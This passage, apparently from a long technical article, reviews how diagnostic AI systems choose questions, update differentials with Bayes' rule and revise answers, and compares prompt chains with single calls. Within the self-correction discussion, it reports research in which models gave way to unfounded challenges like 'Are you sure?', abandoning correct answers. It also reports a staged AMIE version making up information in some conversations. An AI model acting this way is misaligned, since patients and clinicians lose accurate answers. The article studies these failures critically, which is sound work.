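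Software can calculate the gain of several questions before each turn and ask the best one. In *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes questions that would support each disease on the differential, plus one about a disease that isn't on it. For each question, the model estimates how a yes or a no would change the differential. The software then picks the question with the highest score. The score is based on information gain but treats closely related diseases as partly the same.

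One test case was a 50-year-old man with severe pain in his lower chest. An ordinary version of the system generated ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and circulation, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify generated questions about whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or drunk alcohol, and it correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

On 469 cases with most of the clinical details hidden, MedClarify was 5.7 points more accurate than the ordinary version when both used Llama 3.3, and it asked slightly fewer questions. With GPT-5.1 the gain was only 1.2 to 2.3 points, perhaps because a stronger model already chooses better questions. The simulated patients gave clear yes-or-no answers, which real patients often don't.

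Calculating gains at every turn is slow. In the Twenty Questions experiments, one such method took about 40 minutes per game, while a model trained in advance to ask informative questions took 39 seconds.

Chen and colleagues had already used training in 2024. They wrote 48,020 synthetic cases from disease encyclopedias and built examples in which the next question was about the symptom that would most reduce entropy. As written, however, their formula covers only the case where the patient has the symptom, so it would value the question about lying flat at 0.73 bits instead of 0.35.

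Kriz and colleagues train a model to reason and then ask a question. Its reward is the question's expected information gain, averaged over all the possible answers. GPT-5 estimates how likely each answer is for each candidate, so the reward doesn't depend on the trained model's own beliefs. Without this training, letting the model reason before each question made it solve fewer games in every category.

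For a test in medicine, they trained the model on Twenty Questions games about diseases and then had it interview MediQ's simulated patients. It asked each patient five questions, and GPT-5 chose the final answer from the transcript. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin diseases that were not among the training candidates, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties the training did not cover. That is four more correct answers out of 95 and five more out of 92, so either difference could be due to chance.

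## Revising the answer

A later call to the model can revise a differential diagnosis using new evidence, such as a patient's reply or a test result, or using only the earlier text and an instruction to criticise it. New evidence can overturn an answer that was reasonable when the model gave it, whereas self-criticism helps only if the model made a mistake that it can recognise on a second reading.

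### Updating on a patient's reply

The second breathless patient started with probabilities of 0.5 for heart failure, 0.3 for a clot and 0.2 for pneumonia. The system asks whether lying flat makes the breathlessness worse, which is the question with the highest expected information gain, and the patient says no. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each diagnosis d after evidence e:

P(d | e) = P(d) P(e | d) / Σ_d′ P(d′) P(e | d′).

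| Diagnosis | Probability before | Chance of a "no" | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Clot in the lung | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Pneumonia | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The products add up to 0.53, the overall chance of a "no", and dividing each product by 0.53 gives the last column. Heart failure drops from first place to last because only one in five patients with heart failure would give this answer. The answer hardly helps to distinguish a clot from pneumonia. A clot was 1.5 times as likely as pneumonia before the answer and is 1.7 times as likely after it.

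The rule gives the same result regardless of the order in which the findings arrive, unlike the models in the anchoring experiments. It also can't raise the probability of a diagnosis that starts at zero or isn't on the list, so a revision prompt needs to let the model add new diagnoses as well as reorder the old ones.

A language model doesn't do this multiplication unless someone asks it to. Everything in its context influences the new probabilities it writes, but Bayes' rule is still a useful standard for judging them.

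### Counting the same reply twice

Suppose the summary call writes "not worse lying flat", and the next call receives both the summary and the transcript. The model now has two lines of text about one reply. If it treats them as separate evidence, it in effect applies the rule twice, and the probabilities become 0.05 for heart failure, 0.62 for a clot and 0.33 for pneumonia.

The double count adds no information about the patient, but it could change what a system does next. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.6 would keep asking questions after the correct update, but would stop and diagnose a clot after the double count.

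In the 2025 version of AMIE, the call that generates the differential diagnosis also receives the existing differential, which may already take the patient's reply into account, so the reply could be counted again. If a system applied the same "no" on each of five turns, the probability of heart failure would fall below 0.001.

A developer can avoid this by having the call either start again from the original probabilities and use every finding once, or start from the latest differential and use only what the patient has said since. The problem arises when the call combines the latest differential with the full list of findings.

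Overlapping findings cause a subtler version of the problem. A patient whose breathing is no worse lying flat will probably also say they don't need extra pillows at night. Multiplying the probabilities of both answers assumes that, for a given diagnosis, one answer doesn't help predict the other. Here it does, so the second answer should count for much less than the first.

It is unclear how often models count evidence twice, but experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that some models react differently to a repeated finding than to an irrelevant sentence.

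### Tracking the right diagnosis as it moves

*MEDDxAgent* (Rose, Hung and colleagues, 2025) revises its differential, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, in rounds. A central program stores the list and the patient's profile. In each round, it can question a simulated patient, search Wikipedia or the medical database PubMed, or request a new ranking.

In one example, a nine-year-old girl is short of breath. The system learns that the problem began a few days ago, is getting worse and comes with a whooping cough. Its first list of diagnoses ranks whooping cough first and croup, the correct diagnosis, second. A later list reverses them. The system had also looked up several diseases and retrieved the case of a four-year-old with similar symptoms and croup, so we can't tell from the example what changed the order.

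To measure revision, the researchers track the rank r of the correct diagnosis over N rounds, with a rank of 11 if it is missing from the top ten. Their progress score for one patient is the average improvement per round:

(1 / (N − 1)) Σₜ (rₜ − rₜ₊₁) = (r₁ − r_N) / (N − 1).

The right-hand side follows because the intermediate ranks cancel, so a system that drops the right diagnosis halfway through and then recovers it gets the same score as one that improves steadily.

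Rose and colleagues report that the full system improved top-1 accuracy by more than ten percentage points when it started with only partial information about the patient. This held for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Much of that gain presumably comes from having more facts, so it is weak evidence of how well the models used each one.

### The AMIE clinic study

Brodeur and colleagues tested revision with real patients in a study of AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic from April to November 2025. They released the results in March 2026. *The Lancet* published the study in October, as Schaekermann (2026), one of the researchers, announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

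One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked about the complaint, restated what it had understood so that the patient could correct it, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Another doctor watched each chat live and could stop it. The patient's own doctor received a summary and the transcript, which included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

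Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the medical records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or a very close match in eight cases, for 88 patients (90%). It ranked the diagnosis among the first three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%). For the remaining 33 of the 88, the right diagnosis was on the list but not ranked first.

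Other doctors compared AMIE's differential diagnoses with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which. They rated the two as equal in 67 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. The patients' doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans for tests and treatment. They had examined the patients, could read their records, and had access to AMIE's transcript.

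The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. The March version reports that they added or corrected something three times. In one case, AMIE had described a patient's past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such chats in the published study.

### Rising confidence in a wrong diagnosis

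Between turns, AMIE wrote a differential diagnosis with probabilities, so Brodeur and colleagues could follow its revisions. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which AMIE ran on for the first half of the study, to extract each differential and compare it with the final diagnosis. They then separated the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first from the 43 that did not.

In both successful and unsuccessful conversations, the probability of AMIE's leading diagnosis tended to rise and the entropy of its differential tended to fall. Uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the differentials in successful conversations were much more accurate from the first turn, and they improved further as AMIE asked more questions. In unsuccessful conversations, they were about as accurate at the end as at the start.

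Some rise in confidence is normal, because evidence usually narrows the list of possible diagnoses. But a doctor who looked only at AMIE's stated confidence would have had little warning of which conversations had gone wrong.

Brodeur and colleagues compare this with premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early and stops considering others. They also cite research finding that doctors' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy and that experts formed good hypotheses earlier than novices. They conclude that simply showing doctors the model's reasoning is unlikely to improve diagnosis. Their study didn't test this, since the doctors never saw AMIE's reasoning traces.

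Premature closure is a plausible explanation, but others also fit the data. Some patients may have had conditions that nobody could identify from a text chat. Part of the contrast also comes from sorting the conversations by their final answers, because a group selected for wrong final answers can hardly show much improvement. AMIE may also have counted the same replies repeatedly, which would have made it more confident without making it more accurate, but the study provides no direct evidence of this.

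The accuracy figures are also limited because no test confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. In those cases the record mostly reflects the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list first, so AMIE could have influenced the standard used to judge it. Accuracy was slightly lower in the 46 cases with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

The study took place at one clinic, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and patients needed a computer to take part. Halfway through, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow.

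### Criticism without new evidence

When a model criticises its own draft, it has no new information about the patient. The second call can still help because it gives the model more computation and a different task, and finding an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it. But it can also make a good answer worse.

Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is

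p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c,

so revision helps only if c/b is greater than p/(1 − p). If half the first answers are right, the model has to correct wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones. If 80% are right, the rate has to be more than four times as high. Self-criticism therefore has to become more selective as first drafts improve.

The best-known positive result is *Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues. One model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, and can repeat the cycle several times. Across seven tasks, including writing dialogue and improving code, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. There was almost no gain on mathematical word problems, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%.

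In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems and try again, without any hint about whether the answers were right. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Self-Refine worked best on tasks where a draft could be improved in many small ways, such as making a reply more engaging. A math problem usually has one right answer, and the model has to detect whether its own answer is correct.

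### How some gains became inflated

Huang and colleagues identified two problems with earlier evidence for self-correction. The first was that, in some experiments, software checked each answer against an answer key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong. This sets b to zero, so accuracy can't fall.

When GPT-3.5 revised its answers with an answer key, its score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, its score fell to 41.8% after two rounds of revision. A program that started at 75.8% and guessed at random among the remaining options whenever the key marked it wrong would reach about 88% after two more tries. So a large gain with an answer key need not involve any self-criticism, and a clinic has no such key when a patient needs a diagnosis.

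The second problem was a weak first prompt. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a text that included a long list of given concepts. The feedback prompt made clear that the text should include all of them, but the first prompt did not. Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Much of the original gain came from stating the requirement, which the first prompt could have done.

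A fair test therefore gives the first call the same instructions as the critic and lets the model decide for itself when to revise.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a more structured self-check. The model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft.

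In the stronger versions, the model answers the questions without the draft in its context. If it has listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, it gets the question of where she was born in a separate call. The model is more likely to answer Chicago when it can't copy its earlier mistake. On one set of questions that called for lists, the method raised the share of correct items from 17% to 36%.

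This works because the model already has the right fact but fails to use it when it writes the list. The same approach could catch a false claim in a differential diagnosis, such as that heart failure usually makes only one leg swell, but it couldn't determine whether this patient's leg is swollen.

### What newer models can correct

Later results are more favourable to self-correction than those of 2023. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' chains of thought and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by using the right value without mentioning the error. Even models without special training in long reasoning recovered.

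Planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than its own mistakes, because an inserted error may be text the model would have been unlikely to write.

The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found substantial gains from self-correction, particularly on complex tasks that required several reasoning steps or specialist knowledge. Methods that used outside resources improved answers more consistently. Models can therefore sometimes correct their reasoning, contrary to earlier blanket claims that they can't, but the gains depend on the task and method.

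Revision also depends on what the later calls receive. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026), a model proposes an answer, comments on whether it is correct and then makes a final choice. This beat chain-of-thought prompting on questions that required combining several passages. But every stage had access to the relevant passages, which the researcher had selected in advance. The model could reread the evidence as well as its own draft, which it could not do in a diagnostic chain that passes on only a summary.

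### When the feedback is perfect

A revision can fail because the criticism is wrong or because the model doesn't act on it properly. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the first cause in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as an exact word count or a required word in a certain position. After each draft, the software listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

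| Model | Average success over three kinds of task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The two best models almost always succeeded. Among the rest, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, surprisingly did better than several larger ones. Better first drafts don't explain its lead. When Jiang and colleagues had pairs of models revise the same drafts on the word-count tasks, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the model it was paired with. It also did better when revising the other models' drafts than its own.

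Some models barely responded to the feedback. One version of Qwen3 typically left the word count unchanged when the software prompted it to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20. Failing models also tended to repeat earlier drafts, and once they did, they were much less likely to succeed. Deleting the earlier dialogue changed how often they stopped repeating drafts but didn't reliably improve the final result.

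*Feedback Friction* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that models stopped improving on reasoning tasks below the level they should have been able to reach, even after several rounds of high-quality feedback. The feedback came from a source with access to the correct answers.

The strongest current models can follow exact instructions about a text almost perfectly, so the difficulty is now finding criticism worth following. This is harder in medical diagnosis, where no software can detect that the first diagnosis on a differential is wrong.

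### What an outside source adds

A model can base some of that criticism on search results. Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, used a version of AMIE that drafts a response with a differential diagnosis, writes search queries, criticises the draft using the results, and then revises it.

The search results contain no new findings about the patient, but they can correct the model's estimate of how often a disease causes a finding, which is P(e | d) in Bayes' rule. If a model wrongly estimated that clots usually cause breathlessness that worsens when the patient lies flat, a good medical page could correct the estimate, and the same "no" would then lead to a different ranking.

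This version of AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 83.0% of 100 written eye cases. Three of nine ophthalmologists read each case, and the group averaged 83.7% before seeing AMIE's answers. AMIE's score is for the whole loop, so it doesn't show how much the search and critique improved on the draft.

The same experiment provides better evidence about revision by people. After reading AMIE's response, the ophthalmologists changed their differential in 32.3% of cases:

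| Ophthalmologists | First diagnosis correct before | First diagnosis correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 89% |
| Fellows | 78% | 86% |
| Consultants | 83% | 87% |

After the ophthalmologists read AMIE's response and revised their answers, their average rose to about 87%, higher than AMIE's accuracy. They must therefore have accepted many of its good suggestions without adopting all of its mistakes. A second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from one's own, which is much less likely when a model reviews its own work. Some of the gain may simply come from a second look, because Sevgi and colleagues had no group that revised without reading AMIE's response.

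### Giving way when challenged

A patient who replies "Are you sure?" also prompts the model to revise its differential diagnosis. If patients would ask this equally often whatever disease they had, the question is no evidence about which disease they have, so the differential should stay the same.

Older models often changed their answers when challenged. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged ten models on their answers to classification questions. The models switched 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues responded to correct answers by expressing doubt and asking if the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

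*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro responded to rebuttals that argued for a different answer on mathematics and medical advice. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Because the rebuttals to wrong answers pointed towards the right ones, a model that always gave way would do very well on those cases, so the 44% figure doesn't show good judgement on its own.

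All these models are at least two years old, so the rates may be quite different today. Models can also revise too little, as in *Feedback Friction*, where they failed to make full use of correct feedback. A model needs to change its answer when there is a good reason and keep it otherwise, and a test that measures only one of these can reward stubbornness or compliance.

The AMIE clinic study offers little reassurance here. Brodeur and colleagues note that patients knew a doctor was watching, which probably made them less likely to confront AMIE with things they had read online. Patients may do that often in ordinary use. Some of their objections will contain evidence, such as a symptom they forgot to mention, and the system has to separate it from the pressure to agree.

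## What a chain adds over a single call, and how early mistakes spread

A stage that works well by itself may add nothing to a chain, or it may pass on a mistake that spoils every later stage. The direct test is to compare the whole chain with a single call to the same model. Few researchers have done this, and their results disagree.

### AMIE with and without its stages

Saab and colleagues ran such a test on the 2025 version of AMIE, which can read the photos, heart tracings and documents that patients upload. They compared a plain version with a staged one. Both used Gemini 2.0 Flash and interviewed simulated patients. The plain version had only written instructions for the relevant medical field. In the staged version, further calls also maintained the patient's profile and list of gaps, updated a differential diagnosis, and decided when AMIE had asked enough questions. Another call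 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the correct diagnosis in its prompt, then scored the results.

| Cases | Top-1 accuracy, plain | Top-1 accuracy, staged | Top-10 accuracy, plain | Top-10 accuracy, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photos (PAD-UFES-20) | 75% | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| Skin photos (SCIN) | 49% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Clinical documents | 89% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Heart tracings (PTB-XL) | 20% | 28% | 46% | 61% |

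The stages raised top-1 accuracy on all four sets, by about eight percentage points on average, but they seem to have helped in different ways. On heart tracings, top-10 accuracy rose more than top-1, so the staged version often listed a correct diagnosis that the plain version left out. On the PAD-UFES-20 skin photos, top-1 accuracy rose by nine points and top-10 accuracy by only four, so much of the top-1 gain came from ranking the correct diagnosis higher.

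Other scores changed less. On a five-point scale, information gathering improved by at most 0.17 and management plans by at most 0.29. The staged version made up information in 4% of the conversations about clinical documents, and the plain version in none.

The stages changed which questions AMIE asked, so the two versions based their diagnoses on different conversations. The test therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better evidence and how much from better use of it. The automatic scoring is a smaller worry. Saab and colleagues compared their rater with medical specialists on information gathering, management plans and hallucinations, and found that it agreed with specialists about as well as they agreed with each other. They did not repeat this check for diagnostic accuracy, but that is easier to score because the rater only has to compare a list of diagnoses with a known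 answer.

### Chains built from small models

The largest reported gain comes from a much smaller model. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, describe software for running small language models on multi-step tasks. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the same kinds of task as a single prompt and as a chain of three or four steps:

| Task | Single prompt succeeded | Chain succeeded |
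|---|---|---|
| Research | 67% | 89% |
| Analysis | 71% | 91% |
| Writing code | 58% | 83% |
| Tasks spanning three or more fields | 54% | 81% |
| Average | 62.5% | 86% |

These tasks divide naturally into steps. In the paper's sample chain, one step searches the web for sources, the next analyses them and the last writes a report. Srivastava and colleagues do not say alongside these figures how many tasks they used or who or what judged success, so it is hard to say how far the result would apply to other work.

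Their software also estimates how complex each request is and splits only the complex ones. This selective splitting added 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 7.9% for one with 32 billion. So the benefit of splitting does not simply shrink as models grow, at least within this range.

Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, got much less encouraging results from the same seven-billion-parameter model. Their chain uses five calls, one each to restate the task, plan, solve, check and deliver a final verdict. They compared it with a single call and with a pair of calls in which the second reviews the first, testing all three on GSM8K (math word problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

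| Method | GSM8K | Tokens per math problem | Seconds per math problem | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 75.0% | 295 | 4.7 | 96.3% |
| Five roles, passing JSON | 45.0% | 8,688 | 57.5 | 56.0% |
| Five roles, passing plain text | 82.0% | 3,098 | 30.4 | 81.7% |
| Solve, then review | 86.2% | 416 | 6.5 | 66.5% |

JSON is a strict text format that software can read easily. The small model produced invalid JSON 30–40% of the time, and the software passed the broken fragments on as raw text. By the third or fourth role, the chain had drifted far from the original question. Letting the roles write ordinary sentences recovered 37 points on GSM8K, although the JSON version attempted only 200 of the 500 problems. A stronger model would probably handle the format without trouble.

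The two-call method seems to beat both the single call and the five roles at mathematics, but nearly all of its lead over the 75.0% baseline comes from its first call, which scored 85.4% on its own. The second call, a review, fixed five answers and broke one. The first call presumably beat the baseline because of how its prompt was worded. It also did better than the five-role chain, using 376 tokens where the chain used more than 3,000. The plain-text chain's seven-point lead over the baseline therefore doesn't show that it improved on what the model could do in one call.

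On the programming problems, the review broke 51 of 156 correct solutions and repaired four of the eight wrong ones. Its prompt required a complete function every time, so the model rewrote code that already worked. When Prajapati and Mohite removed that requirement, the review repaired two solutions and broke none.

### One wrong file path

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, compared a single call with a chain on a realistic data analysis task. Six models had to combine 12 files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify people who had been reappointed, calculate rates for each department, fit a regression and draw a chart. For the single call, one prompt described all five steps and asked for one program. For the chain, the model received five prompts in turn and wrote five programs, each needing the files the previous one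 had produced.

The single prompt usually led to more completed runs. Gemini Flash 3 completed all of its single-prompt runs but none of its multi-step runs, which all failed at the second step because of an incorrect file path. The later programs never ran, so it is unknown whether they would have worked. File names are easier to keep consistent within one program than across five separate ones.

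This was an unusually strict test, because the software did not show the model its error message or let it try again. A single retry might have allowed many of these runs to finish. A few single-prompt runs, but none of the completed multi-step runs, produced a regression that could have led an analyst to report a statistically significant relationship that the human analysis did not find. In both conditions, small choices in the early steps, such as how to sort records or treat missing values, led to different final estimates.

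### Did the comparisons allow equal computation?

A chain usually generates more text than a single call, and the extra computation can improve answers by itself. A fair comparison would therefore give the single-call method the same total number of tokens, for example by sampling several answers and choosing the most common one.

None of these four comparisons did so. AMIE's stages required extra calls at each turn. The five roles in plain text used about ten times as many tokens as the single call, enough for ten separate attempts at each math problem. Prajapati and Mohite at least report the difference, so readers can see that the extra tokens were poorly used.

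*ChainWorld* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It combines desktop computer tasks into sequences and presents each sequence either over several turns or all at once, with the same total number of interactions allowed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 completed significantly more sequences over several turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no gain. However, allowing the same number of interactions does not guarantee the same number of tokens, and the two conditions also differed in when the model received each task and how freely it could divide its interactions among the tasks.

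*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) did match token budgets, but it studied reasoning within a single call, not chains. The study prompted reasoning models to skip their usual long chain of thought and measured how often at least one of k answers was correct. With comparable budgets, skipping it gave better results for most values of k. Several short attempts can therefore work better than one long one, provided that something can identify the correct answer. A proof checker may be able to do that in mathematics, but there is usually no such check in diagnosis.

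Comparing a chain with a plain prompt also tests two changes at once, because the chain both specifies the steps of a task and runs them in separate calls. To isolate the effect of separate calls, researchers have to write the same steps into one prompt. When Cui and Alexander did this, the single prompt usually did better. Ventirozos, Appleby and Shardlow (2025), in *Are You Sure You're Positive?*, tried it on product reviews, where models had to identify each aspect a customer mentioned and judge whether the opinion was positive. In a preliminary test, separate calls did no better than one prompt with numbered instructions, so they used the single prompt for the rest of their work.

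These results suggest that much of the accuracy a chain adds comes from its instructions, which a single prompt can also include. Separate calls are still necessary if software has to store or check an intermediate result or if new evidence arrives halfway through, both of which happen in a medical interview.

### What is left to gain with reasoning models

A reasoning model already breaks problems into steps and reviews its work within a single call, so a developer's own steps add less. AI companies have changed their advice accordingly.

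Anthropic's *Chain prompts*, an older guide, says that the more tasks a single prompt contains, the more likely the model is to drop one, and recommends splitting complex work into a chain. Anthropic's later tips for Claude's extended thinking recommend starting with general instructions, reading the model's reasoning, and only then adding more specific steps. The tips note that the model's approach may be better than one a person would prescribe, and that Claude can still follow detailed steps when a task needs them.

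OpenAI moved in the same direction. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its early reasoning models to leave out the phrase "think step by step" because the models do this anyway. For GPT-5.5, which predates the GPT-6 models, OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and the criteria for success, and adds, "Avoid step-by-step process guidance unless the exact path matters." But OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide says that its models without built-in reasoning benefit from more explicit instructions.

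This advice is about wording prompts and includes little on dividing work between calls. The companies base it on experience that they do not describe in detail. OpenAI's exception also applies to much of medicine, because the exact path matters when a doctor has to be able to inspect the differential diagnosis before the system recommends a test.

Experimental evidence is thin, and secondary accounts sometimes overstate it. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, warns that combining step-by-step prompts with the reasoning model o1-preview cut accuracy by up to 36.3%. That figure comes from the letter-string experiment by Liu and colleagues, which compared o1-preview with a different model, so it can't show the effect of adding a step-by-step prompt to a reasoning model. The guide's own recommendation concerns how much a model reasons. It reports more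 consistent results from telling models to "think hard" than from letting them decide.

The best medical evidence is still the experiment by Nori and colleagues, in which the five-doctor procedure made o3's diagnoses much cheaper but not significantly more accurate. For current reasoning models, a chain is therefore most likely to lower the cost of tests and produce records that people and software can check, and it may also improve accuracy slightly. Repeating the AMIE comparison with a newer model would be the obvious way to test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

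### Time and tokens

A chain processes more tokens than it writes, because each call also reads what came before. Suppose a conversation is 2,000 tokens long and each of four calls writes 300 tokens. If every call receives the conversation and all earlier outputs, the model reads 4 × 2,000 + 300 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 9,800 tokens, compared with 2,000 for a single call. The calls must also run one after another, so the patient waits for all of them. In Prajapati and Mohite's experiment, the plain-text chain took 30 seconds for a math problem that a single call finished in five. The JSON version averaged 920 seconds per programming problem, and they stopped it after 50 problems.

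To get better answers, a developer can instead have a reasoning model reason for longer within one call. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, collects some figures on the gains and the extra tokens used. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. OpenAI's models have a similar setting, and OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output. The lowest setting on Google's Gemini minimizes delay and cost.

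The DeepSeek figures are a useful benchmark for chains. If four calls use 2.5 times as many tokens as one, they should improve accuracy by more than raising the effort setting on a single call would. None of the studies above tested this.

### How errors add up

Suppose each stage of a four-stage chain is right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the final answer. If the mistakes are independent, the chain is right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. For the chain to reach 95%, each stage would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

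A check after each stage that fixes half of the mistakes would raise each stage's accuracy to 97.5% and the chain's to about 90%, assuming the check never damages a correct output. As with self-criticism, such damage can outweigh the repairs. Here it does so once the check breaks more than about 2.6% of correct outputs. By comparison, the forced rewriting of working code broke a third of the programs that had been correct.

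Real mistakes are not independent, so the chain's accuracy can be higher or lower than 81%. Mistakes often cluster in difficult cases. If all four stages failed on the same 5% of patients, the chain would be right for the other 95%. If no two stages ever failed on the same patient, the chain would be right for 80%, only slightly below 81%.

A chain can still do far worse than that, because developers often measure a stage's reliability on clean input. In the chain, the stage receives whatever the previous call wrote, which may be incomplete, oddly formatted or unsuited to the next step. Similarly, programs that each work with the right files can fail every time when the file names don't match. Clustering also weakens the checks, because a checking call with the same blind spots as the call that wrote the answer will miss many of the mistakes that most need fixing.

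The 81% figure also assumes that no later stage ever recovers from a mistake. For one early stage and everything after it, a more realistic formula is

P(right answer) = s · a + (1 − s) · ρ,

where s is the chance that the early stage is right, a is the accuracy of the rest of the chain when it is, and ρ is the accuracy when it isn't. If s is 0.95 and a is 0.98, the answer is right 93% of the time with no recovery and almost 97% of the time with ρ = 0.73. The recovery rate ρ therefore matters a great deal, and researchers can estimate it by planting mistakes.

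### How one mistake becomes several

Suppose the breathless woman says that her left calf is swollen, and the summary call writes "both legs swollen". The error makes heart failure a reasonable first choice for the differential call. The next call generates questions about her heart, and her answers fill the conversation with details of her old heart attack. By the time a final call reviews the case, the summary, the differential and the questions all point to heart failure, and only one line of the transcript contradicts them.

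*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) credits Zhu and colleagues with showing that errors near the start of a chain of thought grow as later steps build on them, an effect researchers call snowballing.

However, a model doesn't have to build on a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example in which the correct solution has someone with five apples buy three more, for a total of eight. The researchers change the solution to say seven more, for a total of 12. A model might continue with 12, point out that the problem says three and correct the total, or write eight as if the step had not been altered.

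Aravindan and Kejriwal measured how often 13 models recovered from faults in a partial solution. They gave each model a GSM8K problem and a partial solution, and asked it to finish. The partial solution was either correct or contained one of five kinds of fault, with 100 problems for each kind.

| Fault in the partial solution | Example | Average accuracy without it | Average accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
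| Wrong arithmetic | 42 + 14 = 54 | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Changed units | 240 minutes given as 14,400 seconds | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False claim attributed to the problem's author | The author thinks 40 + 5 = 4 | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | A jump to "Therefore, the answer is" | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant additions | A remark about someone's favourite number | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Wrong arithmetic affected some models much more than others. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 99% to 92% for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did no worse with the error than without it. With 100 problems per condition, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

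Some models corrected the error openly. When a partial solution gave 40 − 7 as $89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and used $33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution for mistakes, and then calculated the right value without saying which number had been wrong. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 + 14 = 54 and halved it to get 27 instead of 28.

The false claims caused a stranger kind of failure in a problem about someone who does five more squats each day. The partial solution had already reached the correct answer of 45, and was followed by a sentence saying that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Instead of adopting that sum, the small model Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as itself growing by five, and answered 60. This sort of damage is hard to trace because a developer who searched the answer for the false number would not find it.

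The results for units are less certain because many questions did not specify a unit for the answer. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct if read as seconds.

All of these models had the original question, so they could recalculate any number that looked wrong. A call that receives only a faulty summary can't do this. The recovery rates therefore apply better to chains that pass on the original text than to chains that don't.

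### Reasoning models recover, at a price

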